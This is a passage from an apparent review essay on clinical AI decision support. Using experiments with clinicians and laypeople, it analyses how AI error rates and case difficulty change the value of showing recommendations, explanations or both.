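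The skin disease experiment measured both effects in qualified clinicians, but the signs were reversed. Written explanations lowered primary care physicians' accuracy by 10.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 2.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the prediction alone is better until the AI's error rate reaches 78%. Neither effect was significant, so the 78% means little, but the result is a reason not to assume that explanations always compare less well with the prediction alone as the AI errs more often.

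### When is the AI itself worth using?

The same formula can compare AI advice with no advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists each made 24 classifications, first alone and then with AI. Their accuracy rose by 3 points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was incorrect.

Two other experiments allow a rougher estimate. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists scored mammograms with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Their decisions were correct 61% of the time without its suggestions, 78% with correct suggestions and 28% with incorrect ones. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* were 70.8% accurate alone. They took the language model's answer 64.3% of the time when only the model was right,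 and kept their own 64.6% of the time when only they were right.

| What is added | People | Gain when AI right, in points | Loss when AI wrong, in points | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, both formats | medical students | 6.3 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Explanation of a single recommendation | medical students | 6.6 | 3.1 | 68% |
| Explanation of probabilities | medical students | 6.0 | 6.6 | 48% |
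| Written explanation of a melanoma prediction | laypeople | 4.8 | 6.5 | 42% |
| AI advice | dermatologists | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| AI suggestions | radiologists reading mammograms | about 17 | about 33 | 34% |
| Language model's answer | physicians | about 19 | about 25 | 43% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that clinicians working alone would have done equally well on the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong. If they would have done worse on the cases the AI got wrong even without its advice, the AI did less damage than the table suggests and the break-even rate is higher. The dermatologists' figure doesn't depend on this assumption because it compares each person's answers before and after the advice.

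Their 30% is close to a rule of thumb from research on automation outside medicine. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an automated aid that is less than about 70–75% reliable may leave people worse off than no aid. The agreement may be a coincidence, but an AI that errs in a third of cases is already of doubtful value, so the averages in the first row give little reason to remove explanations from an AI worth using.

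### When some errors matter more

So far, one added error has cancelled one added correct decision. If each added error weighs $w$ times as much, the break-even rate becomes

$$e^* = \frac{g}{g+wh}$$

With a weight of five, the Wuhan figures give a break-even error rate of 6.3/30.8, or about 20%. This is a much stricter limit, and an AI could easily exceed it. At the AI's actual error rate of 27%, the weighting changes the explanations' net effect from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 2.0 weighted points.

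A weight of five needs justifying, however. An explanation that persuades a student to accept the right medicine prevents a mistake that might have been as serious as one it causes elsewhere. Unequal weights make sense only if the two kinds of mistake differ in seriousness. For example, an AI's correct advice might mostly spare patients an unnecessary biopsy, while its errors mostly lead doctors to miss a cancer.

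Clinicians can be misled by both an AI's misses and its false alarms. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists overlooked 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported none, depending on the display. Their false alarms rose by 29 to 35 percentage points. But a missed lung cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan have very different consequences, so two AIs with the same error rate can fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

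Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while false alarms increase. In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read X-rays with and without two AI models. The first model raised the share of injuries they found from 82% to 88%. The second hardly changed their overall accuracy (85% before, 84% after) but significantly lowered the share of normal elbows they correctly identified, from 86% to 83%. Anyone calculating a break-even rate for a real system would therefore need separate gains and losses for misses and for false alarms.

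### Recommendation-only against explanation-only

Here, $g$ is how much more accurate clinicians are with the recommendation than with the explanation when the AI is right, and $h$ is how much less accurate they are when it is wrong. Calculating them requires four accuracies: one for each display when the AI is right, and one for each when it is wrong. These should come from comparable clinicians judging the same cases. The AI produces an answer even when the display hides it, so experimenters can sort explanation-only decisions by whether that answer was right.

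Mastrianni and colleagues had trauma teams use an information display with and without recommendations, but never recommendations alone. Their odds ratio of 1.44 in favour of adding recommendations is an average at a single AI error rate, 25%. They also didn't divide the information-only decisions according to what the hidden recommendation would have been. The study therefore can't show whether the advantage of adding recommendations would shrink with a worse AI, or how quickly.

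The house-price experiment gives a rough idea of how often an AI can err before evidence alone is better than a recommendation, although its participants were laypeople and its recommendation came with an explanation. Compared with showing only evidence on all three prices, showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 6.6 percentage points when the model was right and by 20.6 points when it was wrong. Some of the extra people who followed a wrong prediction would have been wrong anyway, because one of the other two prices was also wrong. If all of them would otherwise have been right, evidence alone is better once the model errs more than 24% of the time. If half of them would have been right, that threshold is 39%.

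Showing the evidence for a prediction while hiding the prediction itself does much worse on the same calculation. It beats showing the prediction only when the model errs 54% to 70% of the time, because people who saw only the evidence often failed to reach the model's correct answers. A rising error rate could therefore plausibly favour Miller's evaluative AI while the model is still good enough to use, but it probably wouldn't favour a display that only hides the prediction.

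### Do clinicians rely less on an AI that errs more?

These calculations all treat $g$ and $h$ as fixed, but clinicians who keep catching mistakes may start to discount whatever the AI shows them. If they discount good and bad advice by the same proportion, the choice of display matters less, but the break-even rate does not change because it depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $g$. The break-even rate rises only if clinicians become more selective, so that the loss shrinks faster than the gain.

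People don't necessarily become more selective when automation errs more often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared more and less reliable automation on a non-clinical task. With the more reliable version, participants accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and trusted the system more, but they were no better or worse at rejecting incorrect advice. If clinicians did the same, a rising error rate would lead them to reject more correct advice, losing some of the AI's benefit, without catching a larger share of the incorrect advice. The formula with fixed values would then overestimate the AI's benefit.

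Discounting the recommendation might not weaken the explanation either. In the model that Khanna and colleagues use, a student who starts at 30% rises to 82% without an explanation and to 90% with one that doubles the weight of the advice. If the student learns that the AI is right only half the time, the figures are 63% without the explanation and 77% with it. The explanation then adds 14 points instead of 8, because the recommendation leaves more doubt. Even at 20% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among five medicines, the explanation would raise the student from 30% to 46%.

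That follows from the model's assumption that explanations stay equally persuasive. A student who has noticed several of the AI's errors may well stop believing its explanations too. The experiment didn't test this because every student received advice of the same accuracy.

There is little evidence on how reliance changes as the AI errs more often. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation published in 2026, calculates how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' errors below a target. It predicts that novices using an AI that is 70% accurate would get about 26% of complex decisions wrong. Its model of how nurses rely on the AI is based on nine data points from three randomised experiments.

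### When only the outcomes reveal the error

Clinicians can't adjust to errors they don't notice, and some errors can't be detected from a single case. If an AI predicts that a drug will help a patient and the patient doesn't recover, the AI may have been wrong or the patient may have been unlucky. Clinicians need to see outcomes from a series of patients to tell the difference.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from a series of cases in which an AI's advice is worthless. They asked physicians to imagine treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still in development. An AI had labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, without giving reasons. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.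 The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically. The drug worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and did nothing for anyone in the second.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Physicians gave the drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
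| Physicians gave the drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

After all 60 patients, physicians still believed that the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable the classification had been, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable did not give the drug significantly more or less often.

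In the first experiment, the physicians' own prescribing made the labels look correct. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the others. Because the drug worked, roughly 65% of the first group recovered and 48% of the second, as expected if the labels were accurate. To see that the labels were wrong, physicians had to compare only the treated patients, whose recovery rate was 70% in both groups.

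The second experiment removed that problem, since 70% of patients recovered whether or not the physicians treated them. The physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw most of them recover, yet they still judged the drug to be moderately effective for that group. This mistake is harder to excuse, but their rating of 67.6 is close to the 70% recovery rate, so some physicians may have reported how many treated patients recovered without subtracting those who would have recovered without treatment.

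Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The treatment rates also include decisions about the first few patients, made before the physicians could have learned anything, so the final judgements are better evidence of a failure to learn. The study had no group without labels, which would have shown how well physicians judge a drug from outcomes alone.

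The experiments varied neither the error rate nor the display. They do suggest that physicians may behave much as before when errors appear only in the statistics, in which case fixed values of $g$ and $h$ are a fair approximation in the break-even formula. In a clinic, outcomes usually arrive later and less completely than they did in the experiments, so learning from them should be even harder.

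### When clinicians can check each case

Physicians adjusted much faster in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where they could compare each suggestion with the patient's history, test results and scans. The experimenters varied the AI's reliability by changing how often it suggested a wrong diagnosis, but they don't report the two error rates.

Each of the 22 general practitioners diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions that could be, for example, early cancer or tuberculosis. They had up to 90 seconds with each case before the AI gave its diagnosis, and then chose from three options. The AI explained its diagnosis with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each physician used each format for five patients with the more reliable AI and five others with the less reliable one.

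Physicians noticed within five patients when the AI was less reliable. Their average trust was 2.72 out of 5 with the less reliable AI, compared with 4.66 with the more reliable one, and they took 102 seconds per case instead of 88. Their accuracy was only slightly lower, at 95.5% compared with 97.5%, though the difference was statistically significant. The format of the explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, and Chu and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on the AI's reliability.

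Scores this high leave almost no room for a format to improve decisions. They correspond to 31 wrong decisions out of 880, 11 with the more reliable AI and 20 with the less reliable one. That is about four for each of the eight combinations of format and reliability. The flowchart had the most mistakes, about ten, and the decision tree the fewest, about six. With so few mistakes, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference in how well the explanations exposed AI errors.

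The physicians were also very good at overriding the AI's mistakes. If the less reliable version made at least one mistake in every set of five patients, they saw at least 88 wrong diagnoses from it and gave at most 20 wrong answers, so they must have rejected at least 77% of its mistakes. Most of the diagnoses may have been fairly obvious because the physicians had 90 seconds alone with the case and a choice of three answers. With harder cases, noticing that the AI is unreliable might not be enough to find the right answer.

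Reliability did change which format was quickest. Physicians using the decision tree took 79 seconds with the more reliable AI, the shortest time of any format, but 107 seconds with the less reliable one. With the table, the time rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that physicians spent the extra time checking the AI's reasoning. A tree may be easy to skim but slow to verify, so physicians who distrust it would take longer.

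All four formats showed a recommendation with an explanation. The experiment had no recommendation-only group, so it can't show whether explanations become more or less useful as the AI gets worse. It also had no explanation-only group, so it can't show whether hiding the diagnosis would help.

### Radiologists with better and worse AI

Other experiments have varied the AI's accuracy without comparing ways of presenting its output. One is *Effect of Human-AI Interaction on Detection of Malignant Lung Nodules on Chest Radiographs*, which RSNA, a society of radiologists, announced in 2023. According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read X-rays from 60 patients with lung cancer and 60 people without it, first alone and then with AI. Half of the readers used a high-accuracy model and half used a low-accuracy one.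 ecancer reports that they did not know there were two models.

AuntMinnie reports that readers with the high-accuracy AI did better than those with the less accurate one and changed their determinations more often (67% against 59%). These percentages are presumably shares of the cases where the reader and the AI disagreed, since readers are unlikely to change two-thirds of all their readings. Neither their expertise nor their attitude to AI significantly affected their performance with it.

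The 8-point gap might mean that radiologists grew wary of the weaker AI. But they could also have judged each suggestion individually and accepted fewer from the weaker AI because fewer were correct. They still changed their minds 59% of the time, so any extra caution was modest.

A much older experiment found that a poor AI can do harm even where it makes no suggestion. Zheng et al. (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. Depending on the setting, the software marked 90% or 50% of the true abnormalities and added an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did significantly better with the most accurate setting than without the software. Their performance fell as the marks became less accurate, and all seven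 showed the same pattern.

When the marks were less accurate, radiologists also missed more abnormalities in the areas the software had left unmarked. They may have spent their attention on the false marks, or taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. In the formula, the harm from each of the software's misses grew as its accuracy fell, whereas we would expect it to shrink if frequent errors simply made people more careful. That would lower the break-even rate for using such software at all.

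The experiment on acute breathing failure comes closest to testing whether a worse AI changes the ranking of two modes. Heatmaps made clinicians 1.5 points more accurate with the ordinary model and 2.3 points more accurate with the biased one, so the ranking stayed the same. But both differences are small, and the second is not significant. The clinicians also saw predictions from both models in the same session, so they had little chance to learn that one was much less reliable and adjust.

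## How does task difficulty change the value of each mode?

A less accurate AI gives clinicians more mistakes to catch. A harder case makes clinicians more likely to be wrong on their own and may also keep them from recognising the AI's mistakes. Two conflicting predictions are therefore plausible. Clinicians might gain most from an AI's answer and reasons on hard cases, where they need help, or explanations might protect them least from the AI's mistakes on those cases, because a person who doesn't know the answer has little to check the AI against.

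Task difficulty seemed to have opposite effects in two experiments with laypeople. In one, explanations reduced overreliance on AI in large mazes but not in small ones. In the other, which used short biographies, they reduced it when the answer was fairly obvious but not when it was doubtful. Both results can be explained by how much effort it takes to check an explanation and whether checking can establish the right answer.

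### Hard to solve but easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route to that exit drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

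| Maze | Reduction in overreliance when people saw the route (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |

These figures are model coefficients, apparently on a log-odds scale. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of following a wrong suggestion on a hard maze were 5.7 times as high without the route. The effect on hard mazes appeared again in a later experiment with 114 people. The difference between hard and easy mazes is less certain, because the intervals overlap and people rarely followed wrong suggestions on easy mazes, so the route could hardly reduce overreliance there.

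Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort and benefits of each option. People can rely on the AI without effort, solve the maze themselves, or check the AI's suggestion. On a small maze, following the AI's route takes about as much effort as finding one's own. On a large maze, finding a route is hard, but spotting where the AI's route crosses a wall is much easier.

We can write this account as a condition. Let $e$ be the AI error rate, $s$ the chance that checking a wrong answer leads the person to the right one, $V$ the value of being right and $c$ the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

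$$e\,s\,V > c$$

On a hard maze, the drawn route lowers $c$ a great deal. In further experiments, participants who got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") had the same information but had to work harder to use it, and they followed wrong suggestions as often as people who saw no explanation. Overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made any mistake obvious. The 15 people who saw this version never followed a wrong suggestion.

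People also seemed to know when the route was worth having. In the final experiment, they chose between a maze with the route and a better-paid one without it. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 to get the route on medium mazes than on easy ones.

A route drawn on a maze is an unusually good explanation, though, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. Heatmaps and feature weights contain nothing that would similarly prove a prediction wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used "perfect" explanations and acknowledge that real systems don't provide them.

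### Hard to judge, even with an explanation

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which every case takes about the same effort but some have more than one plausible answer. They asked 200 participants to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI model suggested a profession for each biography. For 97 of the participants, the display also highlighted the words that counted most for and against the suggestion. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong about five of them.

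These five came from a set of 14 that the AI always got wrong. To measure how difficult each one was, Zhang and colleagues looked at how far people disagreed about it without AI. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The difficulty measure is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all five professions are chosen equally often. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where 47% did. The score measures disagreement, not error, so a biography that everyone misjudged in the same way would count as easy.

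Highlighting made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose (P = 0.039). In the model, the odds of following a wrong suggestion on a completely clear biography were about three times as high without highlighting. The benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree. Beyond that point, people followed wrong suggestions slightly more often with highlighting, though this part of the trend is uncertain.

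The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues looked at accuracy instead of agreement with the AI, the benefit of highlighting also shrank as biographies got harder, but this trend was not significant (P = 0.118). Their analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between biographies. There were only 14 biographies, so one or two unusual ones could produce much of the trend.

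Zhang and colleagues also report that overreliance rose steeply with difficulty, but some of that rise comes from people who would have chosen the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. On the easiest biography, 92% of people working alone chose a different answer, so at most 8% can have chosen the AI's. On the hardest, up to 47% could have.

Highlighting probably failed on the doubtful biographies because it left $s$ low. Suppose the AI suggests "surgeon" for a physician's biography, and the display highlights "patients" and "hospital". Checking these words takes a second, but they fit both professions. A reader who is sure that the person isn't a surgeon can see that the words prove little, but they don't help a reader who is undecided between the two professions.

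Medical findings can be hard to locate or hard to interpret. A radiologist looking for a small lesion behind a rib has a search problem, much like a maze, and a box around the spot makes the AI's finding quick to check. The box doesn't help the radiologist decide whether the spot is a scar or a cancer. The written explanation of alveolar haemorrhage in Kayser and colleagues' experiment failed in the same way, because the patches it described occur in several diseases.

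A box also makes only some errors easy to catch. The radiologist can look inside the box and reject a lesion that the AI wrongly reported, but if the AI wrongly reports no lesion, there is no box, and the radiologist has to search the whole image to check.

Clinicians seem to want explanations most when a case is hard to judge. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse said that a prediction about when to move a patient to another bed needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that could be confused with chronic lung disease. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people may skip the explanation, and even the prediction, when the data make the answer obvious, but they rely on both when the data conflict. If the findings on biographies apply here, people therefore turn to explanations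 of a prediction in the cases where those explanations help least in spotting a mistake.

### A diagnostic copilot in difficult consultations

An experiment suggests that AI helps physicians most on hard cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a language model playing the patient. The researchers chose difficult cases and, for each consultation, randomly assigned the physician to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant listened in, listed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations.

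After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. At least one diagnosis was right in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment. The gain of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6) came from the harder cases and the weaker physicians. The table shows the change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

| Quarter | Cases, from hardest to easiest | Physicians, from weakest to strongest without AI |
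|---|---|---|
| First | +43.9 (22.8 to 64.3) | +34.8 (19.5 to 51.6) |
| Second | +31.1 (15.5 to 48.9) | +10.7 (1.7 to 20.3) |
| Third | +0.6 (−11.2 to 12.2) | +2.4 (−7.8 to 12.7) |
| Fourth | −7.7 (−16.3 to −0.6) | −3.0 (−14.6 to 8.4) |

Much of this pattern could be an artefact of how Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty, as they warn. They counted a case as hard if the physicians who saw it without AI got it wrong, then used the same consultations as the comparison for the AI. Each case had only about three unaided consultations, so chance had a large influence.

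To see how large this effect could be, suppose that all the cases were equally hard and the AI was useless, so that physicians were right 65% of the time with or without it. By chance alone, at most one of the three unaided physicians would be right in about 28% of the cases, and these would look like the hardest. Unaided accuracy on them would average 28% and accuracy with the AI 65%, so the useless AI would seem to add 37 points. All three unaided physicians would be right in another 27% of cases, where the AI would seem to lower accuracy by 35 points.

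The real cases varied more in difficulty than chance alone would produce, so the larger benefit on hard cases is probably genuine in part. But its size is unknown, and the loss on the easiest cases may not be real at all, since no AI can improve on cases where every unaided physician was right. (Spitzer and colleagues also ranked their radiology cases by unaided accuracy, but with 24 radiologists per case chance mattered much less.)

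The same experiment gives some support to the concern that people can't check the AI on hard cases. The assistant also generated hidden suggestions during the unaided consultations, so we can see how often physicians would have reached the same diagnosis anyway. When the leading suggestion was right, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 82% of consultations where it was shown and 64% where it was hidden. When the leading suggestion was wrong, the figures were 57% and 40%. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong suggestions was not significant (P = 0.09). The assistant still helped overall because its leading suggestion was right 62% of the time.

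Physicians can therefore benefit from AI suggestions on hard cases even if they can't tell which ones are wrong. If they often miss the diagnosis, they can gain from following an AI that is right more often than they are.

These results don't show which mode is best for hard cases. The assistant gave a recommendation with an explanation, and Cusacovich and colleagues compared it only with physicians working without AI, reference books or the internet. No physician saw the list of diagnoses without reasons, or the suggested questions without diagnoses.

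### The same case for a specialist and a generalist

A chest X-ray that is routine for a radiologist can be hard for an emergency physician, so experiments that compare the two also vary difficulty. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 106 radiologists and 117 internal medicine or emergency physicians reviewed eight X-rays, six of which were analyzed. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, and half also had arrows pointing to the area that had determined the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

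The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (P = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-radiologists benefited considerably, but they don't establish that they benefited more than the radiologists. The difference between the groups is 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, based on the P values. Radiologists were already right most of the time, so they had little room to improve. On the one X-ray that participants found much harder than the rest, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

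That would fit the idea that arrows help by shortening the search, but the experiment can't show whether physicians checked the advice. The advice was always correct, and physicians only had to say whether they agreed with it, so someone who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. The result would have been the same whether the arrows helped physicians verify the advice or just made it more convincing. The version without arrows also included written findings, so the experiment compares two amounts of explanation rather than advice with and without an explanation.

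Less expert physicians may gain more from being shown where to look but have more trouble judging reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature weights led to more appropriate reliance in a task people knew more about, but not in one they knew less about. Raees and Papangelis likewise report in their review that people without expertise rely on AI too heavily, especially as tasks become more complex. Most of this evidence comes from laypeople, who know much less about their tasks than an emergency physician knows about X-rays.

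Dermatologists judging skin lesions had the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists correctly judged 63% of the lesions on their own, so the task was hard even for specialists. The AI correctly judged 19 of the 24 lesions, and participants were told it was about 80% accurate. It showed its answer on a scale from benign to malignant, without reasons. When a dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist ended up with the right answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 86% of the time (487 of 569).

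The dermatologists gave up right answers slightly more readily (14%) than they corrected wrong ones (10%). The scoring explains at least some of this difference, because participants marked their answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and anything in the middle counted as wrong. Someone who marked 65 for a malignant lesion could lose a correct answer by moving a few points towards the AI's answer, whereas someone who marked 20 had to move more than 40 points to gain one. On average, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way to the AI's answer. They probably took its advice a little more often than the 10% suggests, but they still missed most of its possible benefit.

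A recommendation without reasons therefore isn't enough to get specialists to accept help on a task they often get wrong. Reasons might have persuaded more of them, as they did the students in Wuhan, but no group of dermatologists saw any. The researchers didn't sort the lesions by difficulty, so we can't tell whether the dermatologists were more open to advice on the harder ones.

Years of practice were a poor measure of how hard the task was for a dermatologist. Without AI, those with up to five years' experience were right 63.5% of the time and those with more were right 64.1% of the time. With AI, they improved by 0.7 and 1.1 points, which is not a significant difference. The more experienced dermatologists trusted and followed the AI slightly less. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the more experienced clinicians agreed with the AI more often, but the study had only ten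 participants, too few to conclude much about experience.

A physician's specialty can also be a poor guide to how hard they find a case. In Prelaj and colleagues' experiment, lung-cancer experts identified 68% of the patients in whom immunotherapy would control the cancer, compared with 77% for non-experts. An AI prediction with feature weights raised this to 83% for experts and 90% for non-experts. A physician can score well on this measure by predicting success for nearly everyone, so the result doesn't show that the non-experts were better overall. A hospital that gave explanations only to junior doctors or non-specialists would be assuming that they find the cases harder. It would do better to decide based on each doctor's accuracy without AI.

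### Hard cases without a recommendation

Hiding the recommendation has a clear disadvantage on hard cases, because the physician may not have thought of the right disease and a display that names it can immediately bring it to their attention. The diagnostic copilot may have helped in this way, since its benefit was clearest when the right answer could appear anywhere among the physician's three diagnoses. Evidence without a diagnosis helps here only if the physician can work out which disease it points to.

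The best kind of evidence probably depends on why the case is hard. If the problem is finding a small abnormality, a mark on the image may be enough, without a diagnosis. If several diagnoses are plausible, the physician needs evidence that separates them. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that difficult decisions need something other than explanations of the model. They suggest references to the medical literature, diagrams that doctors already use to represent heart murmurs, or, as Miller proposes, evidence for and against each possibility. In the condition for checking, such evidence should raise $s$, the chance that checking leads to the right answer. It also raises $c$, because the physician has to read and weigh evidence about several diseases instead of one.

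No published experiment appears to have tested whether this trade-off is worthwhile for clinicians. The closest evidence comes from the borderline trauma decisions, where the only mode clearly better than no AI was information combined with a recommendation. However, that display didn't sort the facts into those for and against a treatment.

Other experiments are unlikely to fill the gap, because few record difficulty in a usable way. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists three papers that asked participants how difficult a case was and eight that assessed difficulty when choosing the cases. Some of the eight used other clinicians' ratings, while others used the severity of the illness or a model's score, which may not match how often clinicians make mistakes. Two papers reported that explanations seemed more useful in harder cases,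 and one reported that they seemed less useful.

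## What happens when the AI errs most on the hardest cases?

No experiment with clinicians seems to have compared recommendations, explanations and the two together while varying both AI error and task difficulty. Such a study may exist but be easy to miss, because this research is scattered across medicine and computer science. The closest designs either leave out one of the three modes or tie the AI's errors to particular cases.

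AI models and clinicians often fail on the same cases. In the melanoma data and in the chest X-ray experiment by Solomon and colleagues, clinicians working alone were much less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong. Clinicians can often correct an AI that fails on easy cases, but they are less likely to notice the same number of errors on hard cases. The AI's overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

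### Experiments that mix error with difficulty

When an AI's wrong advice falls on hard cases, researchers can easily blame the AI for mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, when the AI gave only a diagnosis, physicians were 37 points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap between the same two groups of X-rays was 21 points when physicians had no AI, so more than half of the 37-point gap probably reflects difficulty. The other 16 points come from the help that correct diagnoses gave, because physicians were about as accurate with the AI's wrong diagnoses as they were on the same X-rays without AI. Solomon and colleagues suggest that overtrust explains the gap, though they acknowledge that the X-rays the AI got wrong may have been harder.

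In their trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues deliberately limited the AI's errors to borderline decisions, which made up 15 of each clinician's 24 decisions. If the borderline decisions were spread evenly over the vignettes, about 40% of the recommendations on them were wrong. Recommendations still seemed to help on borderline decisions, but clinicians chose most of their answers before the recommendation appeared, so this is weak evidence for showing recommendations when errors cluster on hard cases. Because the AI made no errors on clear decisions, the experiment also can't separate the effect of an error from the effect of a hard case.

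*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with explanations. In the study, 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to senior physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI was wrong about six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card that listed where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence figure, but the AI's recommendation stayed on the screen.

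When the AI was wrong, participants who had access to the card looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray. This is what we would hope to see if explanations prompt people to check, although closer inspection doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. But the AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for everyone, and if those were harder to read, the card may have encouraged closer inspection of hard images whether or not the AI was wrong. Han and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but with only six images, an adjustment can't fully separate the effect of AI errors from the effect of difficulty.

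### A sepsis model that did worse in complex cases

The most detailed evidence on imperfect AI advice in hard cases comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first examined how an AI model's quality changed with case complexity, then tested how physicians used its advice in complex cases.

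Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, but too much of either does harm. The model chooses among twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment. Every four hours, it finds the 100 most similar patients in its records and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate among those who received it.

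Sivaraman and colleagues estimated how 6,928 other patients would have fared under the model's recommendations. These patients' doctors had not been following the model, so the researchers gave more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. A patient who lived scored 15 points and one who died scored −15, with smaller amounts for changes in organ failure. The table shows the model's estimated advantage over the doctors' actual decisions, with 95% intervals.

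| Patients | Model's advantage | Difference from less complex or less severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | – |
| Viable treatments varied widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| Abnormal results in at least five areas, such as kidney function | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| Many viable treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
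| Severe organ failure | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

The model beat the doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in complex cases by all three measures of complexity, and the decline was significant on two of them. This doesn't establish that the model was worse than the doctors in complex cases, because all three intervals for the difference include zero. How sick a patient was made little difference. The right treatment can be obvious for a very sick patient but unclear for a less sick one who has heart failure and low blood pressure.

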